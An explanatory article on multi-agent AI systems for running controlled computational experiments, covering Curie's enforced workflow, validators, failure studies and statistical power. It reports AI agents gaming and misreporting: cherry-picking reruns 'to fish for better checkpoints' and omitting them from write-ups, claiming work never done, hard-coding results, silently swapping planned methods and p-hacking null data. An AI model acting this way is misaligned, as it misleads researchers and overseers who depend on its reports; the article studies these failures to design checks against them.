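# Multi-agent architectures for scientific work: how agents that check one another can keep experiments methodically controlled

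## What a controlled experiment requires and how AI agents break it

In a multi-agent system for scientific work, several AI programs share a research task. One may plan an experiment, another may write and run the code, and others may check the plan, the code, the results or the finished paper. Most of the experiments discussed here are computational, in fields such as machine learning, plasma physics and materials science, because software can run such experiments from start to finish without a laboratory.

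The core of each program is a language model, which can only produce text in response to text. It becomes an agent when other software, called the harness, runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, the harness executes it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. The harness also supplies the instructions, the tools and the rules for stopping. It affects behavior enough that *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as one harness paired with one model.

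A model's context is everything it has in view at a given step. Each agent in a multi-agent system has its own context, even when all of them run on the same model, and the agents pass work along through messages or shared files. For example, the system in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) had six agents, one each for ideas, hypotheses, experiment plans, evaluation of results, revision and the outline of the paper. All six worked from one shared folder, and a separate coding agent wrote and ran the programs. The coordinating layer is the part of such a system that determines which agent acts next and what must happen first.

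### What makes an experiment controlled

An experiment is controlled when its design leaves one plausible explanation for a difference in the outcome. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new training schedule improves a program that sorts pictures into categories. The hypothesis must be precise enough that the result could contradict it, for example that the new schedule raises accuracy on unseen pictures by at least one percentage point. The researcher changes the schedule, which is the independent variable, and measures accuracy, which is the dependent variable. Anything else that could affect accuracy (the network, the training pictures, the number of training steps, the software versions) is a constant variable and has to stay the same. The control group consists of runs with the old schedule under otherwise identical conditions, and in machine learning it is usually called the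 baseline.

Before seeing any results, the researcher also fixes the number of runs, the measure and the stopping point. Training involves chance, so the same code gives slightly different accuracy with each new seed (the number that starts the random-number generator), and a fair comparison needs several seeds on both sides. The researcher keeps part of the data, the test set, out of training and tuning, because accuracy on pictures the model has already seen would partly measure memory. Finally, the analysis must be reproducible, so that another person can get the number in the paper from the execution record (the stored code, logs, data and outputs). The designers of Curie, a multi-agent system described in the next section, call requirements like these rigor.

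### How agents lose control

Agents seldom fail for lack of programming skill. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two open research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The agents debugged their code, managed the processors and ran large experiments without human help. But they drifted from their instructions, could not abandon failing approaches, and judged poorly which reviewers' comments to act on (a later section discusses this last problem).

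The simplest breach of control is to change two things in one run. Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment that did this in *The Agentic Researcher*, a guide based on their own work with coding agents. Nobody could separate the effects of the two changes. Their standing instructions limit agents to one variable per experiment. Settings that should stay constant can also change unannounced. Trehan and Chopra's coding agent made up its own training settings as it wrote the code instead of taking them from the plan. Sometimes the control group is missing. The errors listed in *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents try to rediscover published findings, include omitted control conditions and experiments with too few samples to show any pattern.

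Code that departs from the plan is harder to spot, because it still runs. Trehan and Chopra took four machine-learning ideas through their system, and three of them failed. One plan called for a planner that searches a tree of possible futures and trains jointly with a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. Training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour and hit the computing service's time limit. The coding agent then replaced the tree search with a simpler standard method but kept the original name. In this case the evaluating agent noticed and called the name a "misnomer". The experiment would still have been flawed if the code had followed the plan. It used a single seed, and the test environment was so easy that the new method and the baseline both scored almost perfectly, which left no room for a difference. In another of the failed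 attempts, on artificial players that must cooperate with strangers, the coding agent twice delivered only a skeleton of the planned program, labelled as such in the file.

Programmers often put in placeholder values to see whether code runs, which causes problems if the values are never replaced. The third failed attempt compared a new way of training world models with an existing system called Dreamer. While rewriting Dreamer in a different programming framework, the coding agent passed in zeros instead of the rewards from the simulated task. This looks like an accident, and cases that look deliberate are rare. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2 of 135 agent-written papers had results typed into the code as if the program had computed them.

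Test data leaks into development when an agent trains on it or tunes its settings to the test score. Lee and colleagues flagged the use of held-out data during development in 23 of the 135 papers. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) broke down the same verdicts by criterion and counted test-set leakage among those that almost never fail, so the size of the problem depends a good deal on how strictly one defines leakage.

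Reporting only the best of many runs can mislead even when every number is accurate. Suppose a change does nothing, the true accuracy is 50%, and chance moves single runs by about two points (one standard deviation). The best of ten runs will average about 53%, so a paper that reports only that run will show a gain of about three points. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes two models doing this in a test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Their results were compared with those of a recent technique by human researchers that neither model had seen. When they made too little progress, both models reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. In its transcript, the log of everything the model wrote while working,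 Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", a checkpoint being a saved copy of the network. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's omitted them.

After Owen and Bye excluded the gains from reruns and allowed for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, and Fable 5's achieved none. Both models also overstated the novelty of methods that did little or had already been published. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. For anyone designing checks, the motive matters less than the fact that the evidence was in the transcripts and largely missing from the write-ups.

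An agent can also mistake a crash for a finding. Zimmer and colleagues report a run that stopped because the machine ran out of memory, which the agent recorded as evidence that the method does not scale. Such a false negative can do lasting harm because researchers have little reason to return to a method that seems to have failed. Trehan and Chopra saw the opposite mistake, in which their coding agent treated a long but expected training time as an error and "fixed" it by changing the method.

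### How often it happens

The best available base rate comes from Lee and colleagues, a team led from Carnegie Mellon University. They asked scientists, nearly all with present or past posts at US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and for the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents then each wrote all 15 follow-up papers, with no time limit. A judging agent compared each paper with its code and logs four times, and the majority verdict counted. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed this integrity check, and none met all the conditions.

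| Integrity defect | Papers affected, of 135 |
|---|---|
| Paper and code disagree | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| Paper claims work that the agent never did | 68 |
| Held-out data used in development | 23 |
| Hard-coded results | 2 |

One paper can appear in several rows, and a single violation was enough to fail it. The overall failure rate of 84% also hides large differences between agents. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed, and would not have passed even if the threshold had been 90% of the criteria. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model regrade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as the original judge, although it ranked the groups of agents by developer in the same order. The count of 114 failed papers could therefore change with different agents or a different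 judge, but the problem is not small on any reasonable reading of these data.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 numerical claims by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A reader who looks only for made-up figures will therefore miss most of the errors.

Whenever one of these agents ended its session, the harness restarted it, up to five times, and asked it to assess its own work. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found lenient checking in 58. The agents took a narrow test as proof of a broad requirement, or accepted a result despite contrary evidence. In 34 runs, the agent recognized that it had missed a requirement but only reported the shortfall or continued with a weaker solution, even though it could have gone back to fix it.

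### How an early error spreads

Each step of an experiment relies on the output of earlier steps. In the Dreamer attempt, the component that learns to estimate future reward had only zeros to learn from. Training of the component that chooses actions then became unstable, the plots showed zeros, and the evaluation measures became meaningless. Checking before training that the rewards were not all zero would have taken seconds. A misplaced command elsewhere in the code also cut off the new training signal from the part of the network that should have learned from it. The plan itself wrongly assumed a fixed dataset, whereas Dreamer has to gather data as it learns. When the evaluating agent finally examined the output, the baseline was 95% below published benchmarks. The agent judged the signal "completely obscured by the noise of a broken experimental setup", and the only remedy was to rebuild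 the implementation.

Errors also spread through checks. In one run that Lee and colleagues describe, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program that launched the experiments listed them at only one. The agent then wrote a script to confirm that everything had run, but built it from the launcher's list when it should have used the plan, which the error had not affected. The script printed "41/41" while four planned experiments were missing, and the agent kept relying on that figure in its later reviews. More checks against the launcher's list would have missed the same experiments, because the list itself was wrong.

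Trehan and Chopra noticed a related weakness in their evaluating agent, which tended to read the coding agent's summary reports instead of the raw logs. As a result, optimistic summaries led to optimistic verdicts.

Fei and colleagues sorted the failures in 800 research runs into 45 patterns and found that many of them leave no trace in the final report. They also compared two automated judges with human experts on 50 runs. A judge that read only the transcript, in one pass, found 63.5% of the failures the experts had marked, while one that could also inspect the code, logs and data, and run the code, found 80.7%. The second judge also had stricter instructions, so access does not explain the whole gap. Even a reviewer with every file starts after the computing budget is used up, and several faults may produce the same symptom. Trehan and Chopra conclude that verification has to take place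 at every stage, though they base this on their experience of running four ideas, without ablations (tests that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes).

### Checks, gates and error rates

In a self-check, an agent examines its own work in the same context, with its earlier assumptions still in view. In an inter-agent check, a separate checking agent examines the plan, code, result or claim of the producing agent. The checking agent is also called a reviewer, critic, verifier or auditor in the literature. A gate is a point that work cannot pass until a stated check has succeeded, which makes the check binding rather than advisory. For instance, the harness might block training until a checking agent has confirmed that the code implements the planned method.

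Suppose a checking agent examines 200 results, of which 40 contain an error and 160 are correct. It flags 48 results, 32 with an error and 16 that are correct.

- Recall is the share of real errors that the check flags, here 32 of 40, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flags that point to real errors, here 32 of 48, or 67%.
- The false-rejection rate is the share of correct work that the check rejects, here 16 of 160, or 10%.

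Precision depends on how common errors are. If the same checking agent reviews 200 results with only 10 errors, it will flag 8 of those errors and 19 correct results. Its precision falls to 30%, although its detection and false-alarm rates have not changed. A check that is worthwhile with a careless producing agent can become a nuisance with a careful one, and each false alarm can prompt a revision that damages correct work.

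Fei and colleagues found the same failure patterns in all eight pairings of harness and model they tested, and they attribute these failures to the models. They did not test whether a better arrangement of agents could compensate. Their study therefore leaves open whether a second agent would catch what the first one misses, how much computing time it would use, and how much correct work it would send back.

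## Enforcing the order of an experiment: the Curie system

Writing a procedure into agents' instructions is the easiest way to make them follow it, but an agent still picks each next step and can run code that no one has checked. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that a model obeys a rule in its prompt only with some probability. Realistic instructions may contain more than twenty rules that apply at once. A model that kept each of 20 rules 99% of the time, independently of the others, would keep all of them in only about 82% of runs. Limits on repetition can fail in the same way. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a loop that reached 67 rounds when only the prompt limited it to 30.

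In Curie, which researchers at the University of Michigan and Cisco presented in February 2025, the harness enforces the order of the experiment. The agents still design the experiment, write the code and interpret the results, but they cannot skip a check.

### How work moves through Curie

*Curie* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two kinds of agents. The Architect turns a research question into a plan, with hypotheses and variables, and later interprets the findings. The Technicians write and run the code for the planned experiments. The software between them, called the Experimental Rigor Engine, contains a coordinating layer, validators that check the agents' work, and a store for plans and results.

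Agents pass their work to one another through a coordinating layer. When the Architect finishes a plan, this layer has a validator confirm that the plan bears on the research question, a much more limited check than a review of its scientific merit, before a Technician receives it. The Technician's code also goes through the coordinating layer and the validators, as do the results before the Architect can build on them. Like Trehan and Chopra, Kon and colleagues favor checking at every stage, so that one error does not force the researcher to run the whole experiment again.

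The coordinating layer first splits the plan into partitions. Most plans call for several values of the independent variables, and each partition covers some of those values. A partition is small enough for one Technician to handle, and it can fail without stopping the others. The Architect also sees the first results while later partitions are still waiting to run, and can change which ones run next.

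The layer then uses a state machine to control what may happen to each partition. Whenever an agent changes a partition, the layer looks up the partition's current state and lists the states it may enter next. For example, a partition with newly written code may go to the setup validator but not straight to a run. The layer also gathers the information the next agent will need.

Finally, a scheduler chooses among the permitted transitions based on the priorities the Architect has set and which agents are free. The Architect can therefore move an interesting partition to the front of the queue, but the partition must still pass validation, whatever its priority.

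### The validators and the record

Kon and colleagues describe two validators in detail. Before the experiment runs, the setup validator compares the Technician's code with the research question and every variable in the plan (independent, dependent and constant), and follows how the program handles its inputs and outputs. It also looks for hardcoded values, unfinished variables and placeholders such as the zeros in Trehan and Chopra's Dreamer comparison, and checks that the Technician has documented the intermediate steps and expected results.

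Code that passes the setup validator goes to the execution validator, which runs it in a clean environment so that it can't rely on files or settings left over from earlier work. If the program crashes, the Technician gets a detailed error log. If it finishes, the validator runs it several more times to check that the outputs agree, then compares the results with the plan. Repeated runs are good at exposing hidden dependencies and unstable measurements, but they can't detect a program that produces the same wrong number every time, so the setup validator has to come first.

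Curie's software keeps the record of the experiment and lets each agent role make only certain changes to it. Language models forget entries and make others up, and Kon and colleagues worried that a model in charge of the record would corrupt it. A Technician can add results to its own partitions but cannot change unrelated parts of the plan. The Architect can create or remove partitions, change the values of variables and mark a partition to run again. The software checks each entry before storing it, for instance by confirming that the path to a results file is valid, and returns a short error message if something is wrong.

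These permissions prevent one of the less obvious failures described in the previous section. A Technician that runs out of time or gets stuck cannot rewrite the plan to match the easier experiment it managed to run. It can still write code that departs from the plan, but a validator can then detect the mismatch.

Curie also stores every change to the plan as a new version linked to the one it came from, along with the hypotheses tested and the reasons for key decisions. This history, which Kon and colleagues call a time machine, lets an agent or a person return to an earlier state and see, for example, that a variable changed after the first results came in. Keeping the record up to date is also important because agents tend to trust what is written down. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* cites 320 runs with two commercial coding agents in which, without a correction, 90.1% of the agents' choices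 followed an outdated instruction file rather than the existing code.

### Fixed rules and model judgments

The designer of such a system must decide which steps to leave to ordinary code and which to a language model. Ordinary code applies a rule the same way every time, while a model may not. Kon and colleagues do not label each component of Curie in these terms, but a component's job usually shows which it needs. Ordinary code is enough to look up a permitted transition, refuse a write to another agent's partition, confirm that a file exists, or notice that a program has crashed. A model is needed to write the plan, set priorities, write the code, compare a program with a plan written in English, and draw a conclusion.

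Some checks need both automated tests and judgment. A search will find the word "placeholder", and a test will show whether the output changes with the input. But a program contains many legitimate constants, and only a reader who understands the plan can tell them from values that should have varied.

A gate can therefore guarantee that a check took place, but not that its result was correct. When Kon and colleagues evaluated Curie, they let a language model grade the plans, the setups and the conclusions, but they compared the code with the plan by hand because discrepancies between the two are hard to detect. This comparison is the central judgment in Curie, and the system's setup validator has to make it without human help.

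### A worked example: nine search indexes

One task from Curie's benchmark shows how the parts work together. The task is about vector search. Software represents each item as a list of numbers (a vector) and looks for the items whose vectors are closest to a query. Comparing the query with a million vectors one by one is slow. An HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) index links each vector to some of its neighbors, and a search follows these links toward the query. The search is fast but misses some of the closest vectors. Its recall is the share of the true nearest neighbors that it finds, called "search recall" below to distinguish it from the recall of a check.

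The task is to achieve the highest search recall on SIFT1M, a standard collection of a million vectors, while keeping latency (the time one query takes) under 5 milliseconds. Each query returns ten neighbors. The agent has to try three values of M, the number of links per vector, and three values of efConstruction, the number of candidate neighbors the software considers while building the index. This gives nine combinations, each of which can be one partition. The settings in the table come from the benchmark, but the states are invented to illustrate a run in progress.

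| Partition | M | efConstruction | State | Permitted next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 40 | Results approved | Architect analyzes the results |
| 2 | 16 | 50 | Results approved | Architect analyzes the results |
| 3 | 16 | 60 | Setup approved | Execution validator runs the code |
| 4 | 24 | 40 | Setup approved | Execution validator runs the code |
| 5 | 24 | 50 | Setup rejected: efConstruction hardcoded as 40 | Technician corrects the code |
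| 6 | 24 | 60 | Code written | Setup validator examines the code |
| 7 | 32 | 40 | Code written | Setup validator examines the code |
| 8 | 32 | 50 | Waiting | Technician writes the code |
| 9 | 32 | 60 | Waiting | Technician writes the code |

The mistake in partition 5 is easy to make because 40 is the default value in the benchmark script that the Technician starts from. The program would still run without errors and give consistent results, so the execution validator would probably approve it. The Architect would then find almost no difference between partitions 4 and 5, and could reasonably conclude that raising efConstruction from 40 to 50 has no effect. In this example, the setup validator rejects the code and the only permitted transition is back to the Technician, while the other eight partitions continue.

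Suppose that each of the nine programs has a 10% chance of containing such an error and that the setup validator catches 80% of them, as in the previous section's example. There is then about a one in six chance that at least one bad partition gets through. With a false-rejection rate of 10%, the validator will also send back nearly one correct program per set of nine, on average. One bad partition can spoil the answer, because the task is to find the best of nine results and the faulty one may well be the highest.

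The task fixes the number of results per query but omits efSearch, the number of candidates the software considers during a search, and these checks might not expose the omission. A higher efSearch generally finds more of the true neighbors but takes longer. If the plan also omits it, two Technicians may choose different values, and nobody could tell whether M or efSearch caused a difference between their partitions. The setup validator compares each program with the plan, so it wouldn't catch the difference in efSearch. The Architect has to notice the omission. It could fix efSearch at one value, which answers a narrower question, or add it as a third independent variable, which requires several times as many partitions.

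The second trap is that the scheduler can distort latency measurements by running partitions in parallel. Partitions are independent tasks, and Kon and colleagues list parallel execution as one of their advantages. It does not affect search recall, because a slow search finds the same neighbors as a fast one. But if four partitions run at once on one machine, they compete for processor cores and memory, and each query takes longer than it would alone. Partition 9 might look faster than partition 4 only because it ran last, when the machine was otherwise idle. The benchmark also treats parallelism as something that can affect latency, since one neighboring task is to determine how the number of processor threads changes latency and search recall.

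Curie's scheduler considers priorities, permitted transitions and free agents, but not whether a measurement needs the machine to itself. Repeating a run would not reliably help, because a machine that is equally busy each time gives consistent but inflated latencies. Putting each partition in its own folder is not enough either, because the partitions still share the processor. A builder could add a rule to the state machine that lets a partition enter a "timing" state only when no other job is running on that machine. Technicians would still write code and build indexes in parallel. The number of threads would be one of the constant variables.

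### How Curie scored

The benchmark has 46 tasks: 16 on reasoning by language models, 15 on vector search, 8 on cloud computing and 7 on training machine-learning models. Kon and colleagues took the questions and answers from published papers, open-source projects and cloud platforms. They ran each task five times with Curie and with two existing systems: OpenHands, a single coding agent, and Magentic-One, a general-purpose multi-agent system from Microsoft. All three used GPT-4o as their language model.

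| Share of runs that passed | Curie | OpenHands | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design: the plan addresses the question | 97.9% | 83.6% | 82.9% |
| Execution: the code runs and gives consistent results | 78.1% | 32.4% | 6.8% |
| Alignment: the code implements the plan | 73.4% | 40.2% | 35.2% |
| Conclusion: the answer is correct | 36.1% | 10.5% | 2.3% |

Magentic-One did worse than OpenHands, the single coding agent, on every average. It planned almost as well but rarely produced code that ran, partly because it had trouble finding the right files and passing data in and out of scripts. On vector search, its code matched the plan more often than OpenHands' code did (63.6% against 52.3%), but it reached no correct conclusions. OpenHands specializes in programming, so this is not a clean test of one agent against several. Still, it is good evidence that dividing work among agents does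 not by itself make an experiment controlled, and that a system also needs a way to ensure that the pieces fit together and the code works.

The prompt for the two other systems also told them to state a hypothesis, distinguish independent, dependent and control variables, make the workflow reproducible, and use no placeholders or simulated results. They had therefore been given many of the requirements that Curie checks. Curie's lead is some evidence that enforcing rules works better than only stating them, but the evidence is weak because Curie also had different roles, a structured record and additional rounds of checking. Kon and colleagues wrote both the benchmark and the system, and they report no comparison at equal cost (discussed in a later section).

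Even with every step in the right order, only 36.1% of Curie's runs ended in a correct conclusion. Kon and colleagues attribute the wrong conclusions largely to errors at earlier stages, but those errors cannot explain all of them. The code failed to run properly in 21.9% of runs and departed from the plan in 26.6%. Even if those failures never overlapped, they would affect 48.5% of runs, leaving at least 51.5% with working code that matched the plan. So in at least 15% of runs, the code passed both tests and the conclusion was still wrong. On vector search, the field of the HNSW example, the same calculation gives at least 23%. Some of these cases may be due to variables that the plan failed to fix, and others to poor analysis.

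A correct conclusion does not prove that the experiment was sound, either. On the machine-learning tasks, Curie reached correct conclusions in 41.7% of runs, but its code matched the plan in only 39.3%, so at least a few correct conclusions must have come from runs whose code did not match the plan.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models are far better at programming, where many of the failures arose. The same research group also noted that its benchmark's tasks were fairly straightforward to plan and that the hardest ones could be harder.

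A few months later, *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a larger set of 461 tasks from 51 machine-learning papers. Agents got a question, an outline of the method and incomplete code, and had 40 minutes for each task. The best pairing of agent and model, OpenHands with OpenAI's o3-mini, got the design, implementation and conclusion all correct in 1.4% of tasks, and in 0.5% when the code also had to run. Scores on single aspects reached 35%, but the totals were lower because they required every aspect to be correct in the same task. Curie's evaluation had no such requirement, and its four separate averages don't show how many runs passed all four tests. *EXP-Bench* did not include Curie, so it does not show how much an enforced order would have helped.

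### What the enforced order contributes

Kon and colleagues credit individual modules with specific gains, such as the validators with better execution and the structured record with better conclusions, but they report no ablations to support this in either the main evaluation or the appendices. Curie might have done nearly as well without its coordinating layer, or without its validators. Some of the missing comparisons are available for later systems with enforced transitions.

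*BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match. It describes an agent for laboratory biology that drafts a protocol and then translates it into instructions for laboratory machines. A state machine controls the sequence. A language model must first approve the science in the draft. Ordinary code then checks every machine instruction against the limits of 22 instruments, such as maximum speeds and temperatures. If that check fails, the agent must repair the instructions before continuing. All the tests were in simulation.

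Liu and colleagues removed the state machine and the verification separately. The complete system scored 0.591 for scientific validity, as judged by a language model. The score fell to 0.563 without verification and to 0.262 without the state machine. At face value, enforcing the order of the steps mattered much more than the checks.

There are two reasons to treat this result with caution. First, the state machine determines when verification happens, so removing it also disrupts the checks. Second, the system without its state machine did worse than an ordinary agent that never had one, which scored 0.455 with the same language model and tools. This suggests that the ablation left a broken design. The difference between 0.455 and 0.591 is probably a fairer estimate of what the whole arrangement adds. Scientific validity is also a poor measure of the benefit of the instrument checks, since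 they concern the machines.

*Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of enforcement, in finance. It introduces QuantHarness, which turns a written trading idea into a strategy tested on past market data. As in Curie, an agent can only propose a transition. The harness checks that the route is allowed and that the required evidence exists, then makes the change itself. It also limits which tools an agent can use at each stage. With that limit, all 30 runs finished without breaking the rules of the process, compared with 23 of 30 without it. If the limit had no effect, all seven failures would fall in the same group only about 1% of the time. This was a stress test, so seven in 30 is not an estimate of how often agents break the rules in everyday use.

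Other ablations test the division of labor, which is easy to confuse with the enforcement of order. *AblateCell* (2026) describes a system that reproduces published models of cells and then tests which of their parts matter. Merging its planner and executor into one agent reduced task success from 88.9% to 65.4%. Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, compared their multi-agent system with four simpler versions, including one that merged the main roles. The full system solved 56.67% of the 30 problems used to guide its search, 6.67 percentage points more than the best alternative, which is a difference of two problems. All the versions ran their experiments through the same controlled software, so the comparison cannot show the effect of that control.

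This evidence supports enforcing the order in code, mostly because doing so prevents violations that agents have been shown to commit. It is much less certain that this also leads to more correct conclusions. No one has yet published a test of this that gives the same agents and validators a research task and varies only whether the harness or the prompt sets the order.

### Tighter and looser gates

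For a builder, the most useful change later systems have made to Curie's design is to stop agents from altering the constant variables. Curie lets a Technician write the whole experiment, then checks that those variables did not change. In the system by Ding and colleagues, agents look for better ways to select and schedule training data, and the harness fixes the model, the data pool, the training budget, the evaluation and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. An agent submits only the strategy under test, and separate software runs it under those conditions.

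For the nine search indexes, this would mean that the harness controlled the timing script, the data, efSearch and the number of threads, and passed M and efConstruction to the program. The hardcoded 40 in partition 5 could not have occurred. This approach is less flexible because someone has to know in advance what should vary, which is realistic when comparing nine settings of one index but much less so in open-ended research.

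The record of states matters more in long experiments. At Meta, where training a single recommendation model can take days, *Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each idea its own state file and often its own server, so that a failed training job cannot block or corrupt the others. Language models diagnose failures and decide what to try, but scripts check the preconditions and write the new state, because one wrong field in the file could derail the whole experiment. In autonomous mode, the system keeps its technical checks but skips four points at which a person would otherwise approve the work, including the code review and the start of training.

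A state machine also needs a way to return to earlier stages. In *Argus* (2026), a system for long research projects, work can only stay at its current stage, advance by one stage or return to an earlier one. After a return, the system must also deal with everything that depended on the faulty step. *EDM-ARS* (2026) describes a system for research on educational data whose coordinating layer reruns the earliest agent that the critic has faulted and then every agent after it. In the HNSW example, a change to efSearch would invalidate all nine partitions, including the two with approved results.

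Builders also have to decide what happens when work keeps failing. In *EDM-ARS*, the critic can pass the work, ask for a revision or stop the project. After two unsuccessful revisions, by default, the system writes the paper anyway and labels it "UNVERIFIED". The critic is then no longer strictly a gate, and the label protects readers only if it stays attached to the paper. QuantHarness also allows a fixed number of attempts, but if they all fail, it stops without an accepted strategy and keeps the evidence of what went wrong. QuantHarness's policy is safer for an experiment whose result other agents will build on, because a later agent may read the result and ignore the label.

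## Reviewing the design before anything runs

A flaw in the plan can survive every later check, as the missing efSearch setting could in the example of the nine search indexes. Curie's check of the plan would not prevent this, because it covers only the plan's relevance to the research question. A full design review has to establish whether the experiment, run exactly as written, could show that the hypothesis is wrong. The review takes little compute, because the checking agent only reads documents, and it happens before the compute-heavy runs start.

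### Six steps before the main runs

The procedure below combines the practices of several systems and statistical guides, none of which covers all six steps.

| Step | Who does it | What the gate requires |
|---|---|---|
| State the hypothesis and its rivals | Planning agent; checking agent adds rivals | For each rival, a run that would come out differently if the rival were true |
| Name the primary comparison | Planning agent | One measure, one baseline and the smallest difference that matters |
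| Look for confounds and leakage | Checking agent, with scripts | A list of all differences between the two sides, each one removed or justified; no test data in training or tuning |
| Check statistical power | Checking agent chooses the inputs; a script calculates | Enough test items and enough runs |
| Fix the analysis in writing | Planning agent writes; checking agent approves | A locked file with the test, the exclusions, the stopping point and the decision rule |
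| Release the compute | Harness | Every entry present and no blocking objection open |

In the training schedule example, the hypothesis might be that the new schedule raises accuracy from 80% to 82%. A gain could also appear because the new runs trained for more steps, because the agent spent more effort tuning them, or because some test pictures were in the training data. To control for the first two explanations, the plan should give the old schedule as many steps and tuning attempts as the new one.

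A confound is an uncontrolled difference between the two sides of a comparison that could explain the result. The checking agent should look for confounds in the configuration files, because a summary of the plan tends to mention only the intended difference. Such independent audits remain "close to absent" in autonomous research, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026).

A script can search the training data for test items, but someone has to read the plan to find other leaks, such as a rule that picks the best checkpoint by its test score. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), scientists working with the system used audit agents to prevent test-set leakage and detect forbidden internet downloads.

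The planning agent can answer an objection by changing the plan or by giving evidence against the objection, but the checking agent decides whether the answer is good enough. The harness should allow a small budget for pilot runs before the plan passes review, using data outside the test set, because choosing the size of an experiment requires a rough estimate of how noisy its results will be.

### How large the experiment must be

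Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects a real effect of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of a false positive when there is no effect. For two accuracies measured on separate sets of test items, the number of items needed in each arm is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the baseline accuracy and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 80% to 82%, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.16 / 0.0004, or about 6,300 items per arm. Because d is squared, detecting a one-point rise would take four times as many. With 1,000 items per arm, the experiment could not reliably detect a difference smaller than five points.

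An experiment needs fewer items if both arms use the same ones. The number then depends on how often the two programs disagree, meaning that one gets an item right and the other gets it wrong. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives the adjustment, which amounts to replacing 2p(1 − p) in the formula with the share of items on which they disagree. If that share is 10%, about 2,000 items are enough. If the two programs made their errors independently, they would disagree on 32% of items and the saving would disappear.

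The same reasoning can show that an existing test is too small. *PolyRoute* (2026) introduces a multilingual benchmark with 322 test items, on which the five best fine-tuned systems disagree 3.6% of the time on average. At a stricter 1% risk of a false positive, the benchmark can only detect differences of at least 3.6 points among these systems. The largest gap between any two is 2.8 points, so the benchmark cannot rank them.

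All of this assumes the items are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) about three times as large, so nine questions on that test gave about as much precision as one independent question.

Adding test items also doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If single runs vary by two points (one standard deviation), as in the earlier example of the best of ten runs, detecting a two-point gain takes about 16 runs with each schedule, by the same kind of calculation. With three runs each, the detectable difference is between four and five points, and even that is optimistic for so few runs. An agent that reports one run per schedule on a very large test set has measured two particular networks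 precisely but learned little about the schedules.

A script should do the arithmetic, and the checking agent should judge the inputs. The agent should be especially suspicious of d, the assumed effect, because a planning agent with a small budget can make any experiment look large enough by choosing a large d. The value of d should be based on the smallest gain that would matter to someone. If the budget is too small to detect that gain, the agents can narrow the question or label the experiment exploratory.

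### Counting the comparisons

Each comparison at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect. With 20 such independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each is tested at 0.25%. In the accuracy example, this raises the required sample from about 6,300 items per arm to nearly 12,000. Naming one primary comparison in advance keeps the requirement at about 6,300, and the other 19 can still appear in the paper as exploratory results.

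The number of comparisons is easy to underestimate. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons, and so does searching for the best of nine indexes. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalyzed a public ranking of nine language models, correcting for all 36 comparisons, and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

A correction for multiple comparisons works only if the list of comparisons does not depend on the results. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. Depending on the agent, between 54% and 98% of the reports contained a significant result, whereas valid tests would have produced about 5%. Some agents applied a correction, but this did not solve the problem because they had chosen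 which comparisons to count after looking at the data.

Gunsilius and colleagues also propose a correction for when nobody specified the analysis in advance. They reset the agent and rerun it on many random subsamples of the data. If the agent picks the same analysis twice as often on subsamples that favor the result as overall, the method doubles the reported p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect), for example from 0.03 to 0.06. In simulations, this brought the false positive rate back to near 5%. But the method takes many runs and works only if the agent picks the same analysis reasonably often. They acknowledge that fully specifying the analysis in advance would avoid the problem, but would sacrifice the flexibility that makes agents useful.

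### What the written plan must contain

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template for studies in which AI models are the participants. Preregistration means publicly committing to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. Researchers using the template record the exact model versions, the full text of the prompts, the primary outcome, the statistical test, the decision rule and the grounds for excluding a response. They also record the history of pilot tests, since they may have kept only the prompt that produced the expected pattern. To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether models' estimates shift toward numbers in the prompt, using 2,430 combinations of settings. The effect was strong, absent or reversed, depending on the combination.

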